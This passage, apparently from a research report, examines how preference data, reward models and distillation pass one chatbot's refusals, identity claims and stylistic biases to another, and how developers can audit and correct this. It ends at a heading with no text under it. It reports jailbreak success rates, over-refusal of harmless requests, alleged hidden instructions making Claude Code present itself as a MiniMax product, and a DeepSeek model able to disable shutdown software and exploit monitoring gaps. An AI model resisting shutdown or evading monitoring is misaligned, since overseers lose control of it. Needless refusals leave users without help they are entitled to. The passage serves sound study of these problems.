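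The effect also depends on the starting model. Lu and colleagues gave one version safety-related text at the end of its pretraining. Before DPO, it refused no more often than the version that had read ordinary web text, but training on the same UltraFeedback pairs lowered its refusal rate by 24.0 points, compared with 32.2 for the other version. A dataset that leaves one chatbot's refusals mostly intact may weaken those of another that looked just as safe beforehand.

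Unlike the cases above, *More is Less* (2025) tested preference pairs meant specifically to teach safety. Models trained with DPO on their own answers resisted jailbreaks better than models whose pairs included answers from people or other models. Safety suffered especially when developers simply marked a stronger model's answer as chosen. Scores on general tasks stayed about the same, so ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem.

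When another model wrote one of the answers in each pair, the training loss fell quickly but the trained model was less safe. *More is Less* suggests that the models exploited superficial patterns instead of learning what made an answer safe. As in delta learning, the trained model can lower its loss by sounding more like the model that wrote the winning answers, without learning to recognise a harmful request. Tülu 3 also lost some resistance to jailbreaks even when a safer model wrote the winning answers.

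Over-refusal has received less attention in preference experiments, and the clearest figures come from supervised fine-tuning. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different 10% selections from the same pool of about 300,000 examples. One selection was random, one kept the examples with the highest quality scores, and one kept those that were hardest for the model to predict.

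| Selection | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless but sensitive requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 81.2% | 9.6% |
| Highest quality score | 85.1% | 14.4% |
| Hardest to predict | 76.9% | 11.3% |

Quality scores of this kind may come from a judge or a reward model, so another model can shift a chatbot's refusals before preference training begins. The high-scoring examples contained 1.47 times as many signs of refusal as the pool. When Zeng and colleagues matched the selection more closely to the pool's mix of topics, styles and refusals, refusals of harmless requests fell back to 10.5%, which is good evidence that the mix had caused the increase.

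Their results don't fully support their argument that the contents of the selected data predict the direction of the change. The examples that were hardest to predict contained 1.25 times as many signs of refusal as the pool, yet the model trained on them refused fewer harmful requests. Counting refusals in the data gives a useful warning, but it doesn't show which requests the chatbot will learn to refuse.

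### Safeguards in models accused of distillation

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 announcement that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the models they copy. It warned that dangerous capabilities could spread "with many protections stripped out entirely". The announcement includes no safety tests of the accused companies' models, but others have run such tests.

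The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST reported the main results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI later published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and in July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, examined DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI names all three developers and alleges that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

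| Model | Openly harmful requests | Jailbreaks or less obvious misuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | | Complied with 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for US models |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Refused all of them | Attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time |
| GLM-5.2 | Refused most malicious hacking requests | Public jailbreaks had little effect, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building software exploits |
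| Kimi K3 | | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations |

GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro both refused most or all openly harmful requests, so Anthropic's warning is too strong if it means that such models have no safeguards. The evidence supports the warning better for less direct requests. GLM-5.2's refusals of hacking requests seem to depend on the user stating a malicious purpose, because the exploit tasks stated no such purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, although fewer than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested.

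This gap between obvious and less obvious misuse gives some support to a finding by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with another House committee, that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect. A test with only blunt requests would have made GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro look much safer than they are.

None of these tests shows that distillation caused the weaknesses. The evaluators had no version of the same model trained without American answers, and a developer that spent little on safety training would get similar results without copying anyone. Filters also affect the comparison. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' filters, but ran GLM-5.2 on CAISI's own servers without any filters that Z.ai may use for its customers. This fairly compares what users can get from each model,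 but it is weak evidence of how much of a source model's behaviour a copy retains.

DeepSeek's political answers suggest that a developer's later choices can outweigh what its model learns from other models. According to NIST, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. They probably didn't learn these from Claude or GPT. A developer that can train its own political line into a chatbot can presumably train safeguards into it too. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones. The model could still disable software meant to shut it down and exploit gaps in monitoring.

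### Why a copied refusal may not bring its rule

A controlled test requires measuring the same model before and after it learns from another. Researchers have done this with small models, nearly always by training them to copy the other model's answers rather than by using preference pairs.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, deliberately tried to transfer good refusals from one model to others. They collected answers from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three open models on those answers. On a separate set of prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. After fine-tuning, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma 2 2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3 8B. Llama 3 8B's rate went from 12.5% to 13.9%, a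 difference that could be due to chance.

Gemma ended up far less safe than both its teacher and its earlier version, so it had stopped refusing some requests it used to refuse. The researchers partly blame what they call boundary answers, which discuss a sensitive subject while staying within safety limits, such as a careful account of a controversial piece of history. Another model classified about a third of o1-mini's answers as boundary answers and 57% as simple refusals. Removing the boundary answers reduced the loss of safety, and two of the models became harder to jailbreak.

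A boundary answer is safe because the teacher judged where to stop, but the text doesn't record that judgement. A student trained on a dangerous-sounding question followed by a long, helpful reply may learn to answer other such questions at length, including ones that o1-mini would have declined. A plain refusal doesn't record the teacher's judgement either. "I can't help with that", in reply to the email prompt, could come from a rule against breaking into accounts, a rule against discussing former partners, or a habit of declining any prompt that contains the word "caught". A student needs many similar prompts, some refused and some answered, to tell these apart.

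A company copying a rival's skills is unlikely to collect such prompts. The campaigns that Anthropic described mostly targeted coding, tool use and reasoning, where refusals are probably rare, and a refusal is of little use to someone collecting solutions. Some of a commercial chatbot's protection also comes from classifiers separate from the model, which block requests or answers and aren't copied along with the model's writing.

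Training on harmless examples unrelated to safety can weaken the refusals a student starts with, as it did with the greatest common divisors. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks made students from several model families better at the tasks and more willing to comply with harmful requests. The prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds each example in training, weakened refusals further. Part of what looks like a failure to inherit a rival's safeguards may therefore be ordinary damage from further training.

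*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) found mixed effects when it compared models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. On harmless prompts, the distilled models gave stereotyped answers 10.5% of the time, against 4.9% for the ordinary models, and toxic answers 20.3% of the time, against 17.7%. They were much better at protecting private information, which they leaked 49.7% of the time in one type of attack, against 96.5% for the ordinary models.

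*DART* (2026) also found that a student gained its teacher's reasoning but not its safety. It hypothesizes that distillation passes on explicit knowledge and loses implicit constraints, which would fit the stereotyping result but not the privacy one. It may matter more whether the constraint shows in the training text. If the examples show the teacher withholding an address, the student can copy that habit, but examples of solved equations don't show what the teacher would have refused.

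Reinforcement learning from a rival's grades could affect safeguards differently from copying the rival's answers, because the grader scores the trained model's own mistakes. If DeepSeek had included unsafe prompts among its grading tasks, Claude's scores could have taught DeepSeek's model when to refuse, provided the rubric rewarded refusals. No public test has compared safeguards learned this way with copied ones.

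### Chatbots that name another company

A wrong answer to "Who made you?" is the most widely noticed sign that one chatbot may have learned from another. iFlytek's Spark appeared to name OpenAI as its developer and gave an OpenAI link to a user who asked for technical details. ByteDance's Seed identified itself as GPT, and Google's Gemini-Pro, when asked in Chinese, identified itself as Baidu's Wenxin. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) collected these cases in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* and also tested 27 models, seven of which misidentified themselves.

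More recent models do no better. *Just Ask* (2026) questioned 41 models, and 11 named the wrong developer at least once. Five named OpenAI, four named DeepSeek and four named Anthropic; some named more than one. The paper suggests that text from these companies' models dominates the data other developers use for fine-tuning.

Copying is a possible cause, since a model trained on answers that begin "As a model trained by OpenAI" learns to write the same. But web text could produce the same result. People have posted enormous numbers of chatbot conversations online, and a model trained on them learns that an AI assistant asked for its name often says ChatGPT. iFlytek gave roughly this explanation when it denied that Spark was ChatGPT under another name. Web text is also the more natural explanation for Gemini-Pro identifying itself as Baidu's Wenxin, because Google had little reason to copy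 Baidu and Chinese web pages would often associate a chatbot with Wenxin. The same goes for GPT-4, which has identified itself as GPT-3, since most of its training text was written before GPT-4 existed.

Li and colleagues conclude that models misidentified themselves because of hallucination, not copying, since their outputs differed greatly from those of the models they claimed to be. This is good evidence against simple rebranding, but it doesn't rule out training on some of another model's answers, because a chatbot can learn from a few thousand such answers and still write most of its own differently.

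A third cause of mistaken self-identification is a shared base model. *Just Ask* lists as an oddity that ByteDance's UI-TARS said it came from Alibaba Cloud. But ByteDance built published versions of UI-TARS on Alibaba's open Qwen models, so the answer may come from the base model's training.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that a version of GPT-4o gave confused answers about its identity when researchers used it through OpenAI's API, particularly if they asked which version of Claude it was. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed similar confusion. On the companies' own websites, a system prompt appears to tell the models what they are. Without that prompt, a model's answer to a leading question may reflect its tendency to agree more than its training data.

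None of these studies changed what a model learned from, so they can't separate the effect of preference data from other possible causes. Preference data could in principle contribute. Web text may lead a model to say "I am ChatGPT" occasionally, and if some of the chosen answers in a preference dataset contain that claim, training on them could make it more common. The Allen Institute for AI guarded against this in Olmo 3 by removing chosen answers that mentioned other developers. At least one of the institute's models appears in the *Just Ask* list, under both OpenAI and Anthropic, so either the precaution didn't cover that model or the claim came from another source.

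A chatbot's correct answer about who made it doesn't prove that its developer avoided training on another company's model either. The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that MiniMax used hidden instructions to make Claude Code treat itself as a MiniMax product. The agencies don't explain the purpose, but any answers about its identity collected that way would name MiniMax, so a model trained on them would not learn from them to name Anthropic.

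### When borrowed caution helps and who is accountable

Caution that a model picks up from a rival's outputs is most useful to a small team that lacks the expertise to write its own safety rules, and for requests that nearly every developer would refuse, such as help with a biological weapon. In those cases the rival's policy matches what the team intends. The caution does more harm in medicine, law or fiction, where developers reasonably differ and a refusal can leave someone without help they need.

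The balance also depends on who uses the chatbot. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, selecting for quality raised the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points for harmful requests and by 4.8 points for harmless but sensitive ones. If a chatbot receives 50 sensitive but harmless requests for every harmful one, it wrongly refuses about 60 more harmless requests for each additional harmful request it refuses. If the two kinds arrive in equal numbers, the ratio is close to one to one. A public chatbot for health questions is probably closer to the first case.

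A model can learn caution from another model without also learning to over-refuse. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher that the researchers had adjusted to refuse almost everything, including nearly all of AlpacaEval's harmless instructions. Students based on four different models learned safer behaviour from it without starting to refuse harmless instructions. The method limits where the teacher can influence the student, and the student learns from answers it writes itself. The researchers deliberately distilled from a known teacher for a specific purpose, which is very different from a model picking up a rival's refusals by accident.

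When a chatbot turns away the worried parent because of a habit picked up from a rival, nobody decided that it should. The rival's developer wrote the rule for its own product and usually doesn't know who used its chatbot's answers, and the raters followed their instructions. The company that trained the chatbot chose the data and the instructions, and only it could test the result before release, so it is reasonable to hold that company accountable even if it can't trace the refusal to particular pairs. A team that publishes a reward model shares some responsibility if it doesn't disclose the source models and judges used to build it.

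If the source company follows the agencies' advice and subtly alters its answers to suspected distillers, it deliberately influences what another chatbot learns. If the altered answers make that chatbot less safe, the consequences will also affect users who had no part in the copying.

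## Checking and correcting preference data and reward models

A developer that has the preference data can check it for another model's influence before training a chatbot on it. The simplest checks need only a text search, while the most demanding require training extra models. Correcting a problem is harder than finding it, because a change that removes the reward for the other model's characteristic patterns can also remove the reward for the qualities that make its answers better.

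### Names, origins and word counts

For each answer, a developer should record which model and version wrote it, who or what judged it, and which filters it passed. The developer should also record which base model the reward model was built on. Recording these details during collection takes almost no effort, but they are often lost when datasets are merged.

The developer should next search the answers for the names of other chatbots and their developers. If both answers in a pair mention ChatGPT, the mentions cancel out, so the developer should count the pairs in which only one answer mentions it and see how often that answer won. Deleting mentions only from chosen answers, as Olmo 3's developers did, discourages the model from writing them. Doing the same to a harmless phrase by accident would penalise that phrase too.

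The same count works for any phrase. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines what a reward model with about 7 billion parameters had learned from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. A reader of the study counted strings in that dataset and found "https://" only in the winning answer in 199 cases and only in the losing answer in 940. When just one answer had a web address, that answer lost 83% of the time. An answer with "I don't know" lost 58% of the time. The reward model had also learned to penalize web addresses, and scored made-up ones below an irrelevant fact about Paris.

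A text search finds only the strings someone chose to look for. Few answers include the name of the model that wrote them, and a tone or refusal policy has no fixed wording to search for.

### Recognising the source model

A classifier can learn by itself to tell different models' answers apart. Sun, Yin and colleagues (*Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, 2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, on 10,000 answers from each chatbot and tested it on the rest. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A much simpler classifier that uses only single words and two-word phrases reached 85.5%.

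The researchers then removed or changed parts of the text to see which clues mattered:

| What the classifier had to work with | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| The original answers | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| The formatting alone | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o mini's paraphrases of the answers | 91.4% |
| GPT-4o mini's translations into Chinese | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o mini's one-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

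For each row, Sun and colleagues trained a new classifier on the altered text. A classifier trained on ordinary answers would probably do worse on paraphrases. *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that when a language model paraphrases a text, the style moves towards that model's own, and classifiers tend to attribute the text to that model. If someone has tidied a dataset with a language model, the classifier may therefore identify that model instead of the one that wrote the answers. A developer would want to know about both.

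The classifier works well on new prompts. In tests with four open models, its accuracy stayed between 88% and 99% when the training and test prompts came from different datasets. It is less reliable at telling closely related models apart. It identified which of four sizes of Qwen2.5 had written an answer only 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also can only attribute answers to models included in its training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out of that data, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. A developer should include every plausible source model in the training data and check the classifier on some answers whose source is known.

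High accuracy here means that a reward model could recognise the authors too, not that the data is faulty. The developer still has to find out whether recognising the authors helps to predict the votes.

### Whether authorship predicts the label

A quick test uses each source model's win rate, the share of its answers that win. The developer calculates the win rates on one part of the data, then ignores the text of the remaining answers and predicts that the one from the source with the higher rate will win each comparison.

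In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this kind on EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people chose the better of two descriptions of the emotions in a video. Seven models wrote the descriptions in the main tests, and a simple classifier identified the model 99.5% of the time. A predictor given only the lengths of the two descriptions and which models wrote them scored 65.8, on a scale where guessing gives about 50. A fine-tuned judge with 7 billion parameters, also given the video, the sound and the full text, scored 66.8.

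This may not be a fault in the judge, since a model that describes emotions more accurately ought to win more often. Yang and colleagues therefore looked at the 552 of 1,625 pairs in which the human voter went against the usual winner. The trained judges still chose the usual winner in 63% to 80% of these pairs, depending on the judge, which suggests they relied on something like authorship and made little use of the video. The figures probably overstate the problem. Only one person voted on each pair, so some of the 552 votes must be mistakes, and a perfect judge would disagree with those too.

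A developer has to compare answers of equal quality to separate a bias from a deserved advantage. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, did this for AI agents that choose products, hotels and academic papers from different websites. They compared only items that met exactly the same requirements from a user's request. A language model judged which requirements each item met without seeing the website's name, and it agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. The researchers showed every item in every position on the list, then fitted a Bradley–Terry model with one score per website. Any remaining preference is for the website itself or for something the requirements left out.

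A developer could do the same with chatbot answers by writing a short checklist for each prompt and having people mark the answers without knowing the authors. Pairs with identical marks are the most useful ones. With a numerical measure of quality, a regression can use all the pairs:

log-odds that A wins = q · (quality of A − quality of B) + bonus(source of A) − bonus(source of B)

Suppose a rival wins 70% of all comparisons with the developer's chatbot, but only 58% of the 400 in which both answers meet the same criteria. The bonus is then ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32, compared with the 0.85 implied by the overall win rate. With 400 pairs, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

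This test is worth running twice, first on the labels and then on the reward model's scores for the same pairs. If people split evenly between equally good answers but the reward model scores the rival's higher, training has created a shortcut. If people also prefer the rival's answers, the cause could be their instructions, their taste or a merit missing from the checklist. A rough measure of quality tends to make the bonus look too large, because any merit it leaves out is counted as an effect of authorship. The Mismatch Degree is a quicker version that needs only the chatbots' overall ratings, but it can't make this distinction.

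### Changing one feature at a time

The source classifier can also help identify features that a reward model might be rewarding. In Sun and colleagues' data, "certainly" and "overall" were typical of ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" were typical of Claude. A developer can add such a feature to an answer, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the reward model's score changes.

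*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tests how individual features of an answer affect the preferences of people and models. A language model rewrites an answer to strengthen one feature, then rewrites the result to remove it. The test compares these two versions and leaves out the original, so that both texts carry traces of the rewriting model. The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Three people voted on each pair, and four reward models and three chatbots also judged them.

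The reward models preferred the structured version 89.5% of the time. People mostly preferred the same versions, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half. Without the human votes, the preference for structure would have looked like a severe bias, and a developer would probably have tried to correct it instead of the preferences for jargon and vagueness.

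Chatbots acting as judges had a different weakness, a bias toward sycophancy. They preferred the more sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people did so about half the time. A developer who uses such a judge to label preference pairs can expect some of that bias to reach the reward.

The researchers also looked for the causes in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, on which all four reward models had trained. When only one answer had a list-like structure, it won 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a slight imbalance that most people reading the data would have dismissed. It may still have led the reward models to score technical language higher, but the researchers didn't test this by retraining them without the imbalance.

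With 100 pairs per feature, the margin of error on a preference rate can reach 10 percentage points, so the test detects only large biases. It also covers only features that somebody has named. Refusal wording would be an obvious addition. A developer could replace its own chatbot's refusal wording with a rival's, on both harmful and harmless prompts, and see whether the score rises.

### Features and traits that nobody has named

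A sparse autoencoder can suggest features to test. It is a network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a few "features" out of many thousands. Researchers work out what each feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it. *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied this method to six layers of the reward model that penalized web addresses, with 32,000 features per layer. It used the 2,000 pairs with the largest score differences to look for the features whose removal changed the score most.

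Removing a feature for "I don't know" raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. Other features raised scores. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a plain statement about the capital of France raised its score, as did telling the user that they were right and the chatbot was wrong. But removing the features usually closed only part of the gap between two answers' scores, even after hours of work. Features from the later layers were also harder to interpret. One commenter asked whether it would work just as well to read high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and test the guess by editing, as people at AI labs already do. The author thought the features would help to isolate an effect, but hadn't compared the two methods. The reward model was also small and poorly trained, so its crude preferences may not be typical of newer ones.

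SALVE, Hu and colleagues' tool for finding hidden traits, works on the data instead of the reward model. It looks for an instruction that would have the same effect as training on the dataset. It first replaces the system prompt with a block of adjustable numbers and tunes them until the model fits the data as well as possible, without changing the model. It then asks the model to write out its system prompt in words. The reply is often generic, so SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. In each round it samples 64 possible continuations, tries each as a real system prompt and keeps the four that fit the data best.

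The prompt recovered from number lists written by a teacher model with a strong preference for a particular animal named that animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven other prompt-search methods, none of which asked the model to put the tuned numbers into words, never found a prompt that named it.

The test on preference data is closer to what a developer would need. Hu and colleagues ran SALVE on the Tulu 2.5 pairs they had selected for sycophancy or a wish to harm humans, using five models with three runs each. Another language model used each recovered prompt to make five predictions about how training might change behaviour, and a further one checked whether any prediction matched the trait. For almost every model, at least one of the three runs produced a prompt that led to a matching prediction. One prompt from the sycophancy data included "I will only compliment you", followed by a warning about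 carbohydrates that was unrelated to the data.

As a control, the researchers repeated the process on randomly chosen pairs. The prompts were almost always generic, and the predictions almost never matched the trait. A language model that gets five guesses might well suggest sycophancy for any dataset, so a developer should run the same control on its own data.

Unlike the emission and absorption checks for judges, SALVE doesn't require anyone to name a trait in advance. But Hu and colleagues tested it only on data built to carry a trait. A rival's influence would probably be weaker and mixed with many other influences, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest. It is encouraging that they recovered traits after mixing number lists with unrelated data. One untested option is to run SALVE on the pairs that a rival won, and again on an equal number of pairs that didn't include that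 rival.

### Counter-examples and weights

If a check finds that the reward model overrates a feature, the developer can add pairs in which that feature loses. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to include it, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. For example, if the feature was jargon, a jargon-filled answer lost to a plain one. The paper then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

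| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

RewardBench scores hardly changed. The two features that got worse were structure and sycophancy, which the reward models hadn't overrated before the correction. The models had preferred structure as much as people did and had chosen sycophantic answers less often. The method overcorrected both, so a developer should apply it only to features that a comparison with human votes shows are overrated.

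Counter-examples can also contaminate the data. GPT-4o wrote all the altered answers, and all of them lost, so a reward model could learn to penalize GPT-4o's phrasing. Having GPT-4o lightly rewrite the chosen answers too would put its phrasing in both answers of each pair. A developer correcting for a rival's habit may not need synthetic text, because the rival's real losing answers already contain the habit.

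Another approach keeps all the data but gives suspicious pairs less weight. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules to strip formatting, wordiness or stock phrases from the chosen answer while preserving its content. If this changes the score difference between the two answers a lot, the pair gets less weight in that training step, down to a tenth of normal. For a reward model built on Qwen3-4B, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the better answer has the plainer style. Accuracy on the easy part barely changed.

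When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, overall accuracy was 66.4%, below the 69.0% they got with no correction. Which pairs encourage a shortcut depends on what the reward model has already learned, so removing suspicious pairs just once may fail, as it did with Olmo 3's sycophancy, or do harm.

### Editing a finished reward model

Retraining isn't always practical, especially for a team that has downloaded its reward model. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, change only the last step, in which the reward model multiplies its internal numbers by a list of weights w and adds up the results. Their edit is:

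w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C

C is the direction in which the internal numbers tend to move as a feature such as length increases, and λ sets how much of that direction to remove. With λ = 1, the score no longer rises with length on average across the data.

The edit can also make a reward model value correctness less. Suppose a model had only two internal numbers, correctness and length, with weights of 2 and 1. If longer answers were no more correct than short ones, C would be (0, 1), and the edit would leave weights of 2 and 0. But if longer answers also tended to be more correct, C might be (0.5, 1), and the edit would leave weights of 1.2 for correctness and −0.6 for length. Correctness would count for less, and long answers would lose points for their length. An edit aimed at a strong rival's habits would likewise reduce the reward for accuracy, because those habits and accuracy occur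 together in the data.

Liu and colleagues limit this damage by measuring accuracy on held-out preference pairs and rejecting any edit that lowers it by more than a set amount. They prepare edits for several features, including length, formatting, confidence, sycophancy and emojis. For a new dataset, the method chooses which edits to apply based on how strongly each feature affects the scores, which doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

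Across five reward models, the edits raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. The largest gain was on pairs where style conflicts with human preference, where a reward model built on Mistral went from 20.3% to 56.1%. The researchers also trained Qwen3-4B with the original and edited versions of that reward model. Its answers grew from 274 words to 331 with the original but only to 285 with the edited version, and Claude Sonnet 5 rated the quality of the latter slightly higher (4.53 out of 10, compared with 4.29). With Llama-3.2-3B, quality was about the same for both versions.

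Two of those three tests consist of cases in which style misleads the reward model, so they can't show what an edit costs where the longer or better formatted answer deserves to win. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, report both sides for other corrections. These are their RM-Bench results for the reward model FsfairX:

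| Correction | Accuracy when the better answer has more style | Accuracy when it has less style | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Subtracting 1 point per 1,000 characters | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimating the effect of length and subtracting it | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Fixing selected neurons at typical values | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

The third correction gained 30 points on pairs with misleading answers but lost 29 on the other kind, so a developer who tested it only on misleading answers would have missed the loss. The last row shows Shinoda and colleagues' own method, which finds the neurons most closely tied to features such as length and bold text and holds them at their median values. It edits less than 2% of the neurons and avoids the trade-off, but in this case it corrected almost nothing.

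None of these edits targets authorship directly, and Fein and colleagues found authorship hard to isolate. A developer would therefore have to edit the individual habits it found in earlier checks.

### Balancing the winners

The evidence for correcting the data itself is stronger. After measuring the preferences of shopping agents, Song and colleagues tried to train a new preference into models. They invented pairs of shop names, attached them to real products, and ran DPO on 5,000 preference pairs in which the chosen answer always picked the better product. They varied only how often the better product carried the first shop's name. Then they asked the models to choose between products that met the request equally well.

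| Share of training pairs in which the first shop had the better product | How often models chose that shop afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 24.5% to 28.5% |
| 50% | 49.4% to 51.0% |
| 80% | 70.1% to 75.1% |

The models learned to favour or avoid a name even though every label depended only on which product better met the request. Training on balanced pairs could also undo an existing preference. The three models chose Amazon over an equally good rival 54% to 63% of the time before this training and 50% to 52% of the time after it. Balancing may work less well for chatbots, because a chatbot's authorship shows throughout its writing rather than in a single name.

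Yang and colleagues recommend balancing wins within each pair of source models. If a rival won 7,000 of 10,000 comparisons with the developer's chatbot, the developer would keep all 3,000 that its own chatbot won and a random 3,000 of the rival's wins. It could also keep all 10,000 comparisons and give each of the rival's wins three sevenths of the normal weight. Either way, knowing which model wrote a response no longer helps to predict whether it won. The developer should do this separately for each type of prompt.

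The reward model can still learn to reward strengths that vary among the rival's answers. If some explain a point clearly and others don't, for example, the clear ones still tend to win. But if the rival always checks its arithmetic and the developer's chatbot never does, the data no longer distinguish that strength from the rival's favourite closing phrase, and both lose their advantage. The constant that Zhu and colleagues subtracted from one chatbot's scores has the same drawback. In the example, the developer also discards 4,000 comparisons in which the rival gave the better answer.

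Taking both answers from the same model, as in PRISM's later exchanges, is stricter. Raters find it harder to choose between such answers, so the developer needs more comparisons. Some can pair a better and a worse answer from a strong rival model, which can teach a reward model to recognize good answers without teaching it to favor the rival. In DPO, however, training on the rival's chosen answers would still teach the developer's model some of their wording.

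### Judges from several families

When language models supply the labels, a developer can average the judgments of several models. If one judge in a panel of four favoured its own model family by 7.6 percentage points, as some did in Awuni and colleagues' study, and the other three were neutral, the average would be biased by 1.9 points. A developer who knew which models wrote the answers could remove this bias by leaving out any judge related to them.

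A panel can't average out a preference that all its members share. Many judges like long answers, and the three chatbots in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* all leaned towards flattery. Four judges also cost about four times as much as one, and adding weak judges for variety can make the labels noisier. Human votes on a few hundred close pairs would show whether the panel is better than its best member.

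### The trained model's own answers

On-policy data, in which the trained model writes both answers, contains none of the rival's text. *CroCo* shows how much work this can take. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, or 1.28 million per language. The researchers scored them all with a downloaded reward model and paired the best answer with one that scored about two standard deviations below the average.

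Training EuroLLM-9B on the smaller aya-3B's answers instead reduced the benefit. In the runs that combined seven languages, the average gain was small in both cases, falling from about 0.4 points to 0.2. The contrast was much clearer when EuroLLM was simply fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. Fine-tuning on aya-3B's best answers lowered its scores by 3.4 to 10.3 points in every language, while fine-tuning on its own best answers changed them by between −2.7 and +5.0 points.

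The researchers attribute the gap to the origin of the answers rather than their quality. The experiment can't really show that, because aya-3B has a third as many parameters and probably wrote worse answers. The result is good evidence against borrowing answers from a weaker model, but it doesn't show what effect a stronger rival's answers would have had.

On-policy data doesn't remove the judge's influence either. In *CroCo*, a reward model built on Qwen chose every pair. In a small test on Danish, the researchers also had EuroLLM write new answers throughout training and scored them with the same reward model. This brought no clear gain, while training on the fixed pairs gave about 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that repeatedly scoring new answers amplified the reward model's biases, although the test also used 16 answers per prompt instead of 64.

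The main drawback of using only a chatbot's own answers is that they can't include solutions it is unable to write. A weak model may therefore gain more from other models' answers at first, as Sun, Li and colleagues found in their experiment with Zephyr. Some developers use both. The Allen Institute's preference data for Tülu 3 combined the model's own answers with answers from much stronger models, but training on it still weakened resistance to jailbreaks, so mixing doesn't guarantee safety. A mixture can also preserve the shortcut, because the stronger model's answers will win most comparisons with the chatbot's own. It would be safer to take both answers in each pair from the same model and mix the pairs.

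### An order of work for an audit

1. Record the source model, judge and filters for every answer, along with the reward model's base. Count other companies' names, refusals and common phrases in pairs where only one answer has them.
2. Train a source classifier and fill in the missing authors. Calculate how well authorship alone predicts the labels, separately for each type of prompt.
3. Collect a few hundred pairs of equally good answers from different sources, with human votes. Compare the votes with the reward model's scores. If the votes are already skewed, look at the raters' instructions or the judge before changing the reward model.
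4. Use the classifier's strongest clues to choose features for one-feature tests, and include refusals. Correct only what the reward model overrates compared with people.
5. Run SALVE, with a random control, on data from a supplier that the team has no reason to trust. If the judge is a copy of the trained model, check emission and absorption. If the reward model's base came from another company, use exhaustive token search to look for inherited values.
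6. Balance the winners first, and edit the reward model only if retraining is impossible. Then test the result on pairs in which the favoured source deserved to win as well as on those in which it didn't.

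## Testing a finished chatbot for another model's influence

Most people who suspect that a chatbot has picked up another model's habits can't see the preference data used to train it. They can ask it questions, and if the developer has published the weights, they can also calculate how likely it is to write a given text. Researchers have built several tests that need only this access, but nearly all of them look for text or weights taken from another model, and a contaminated reward may involve neither.

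### Asking a chatbot who made it

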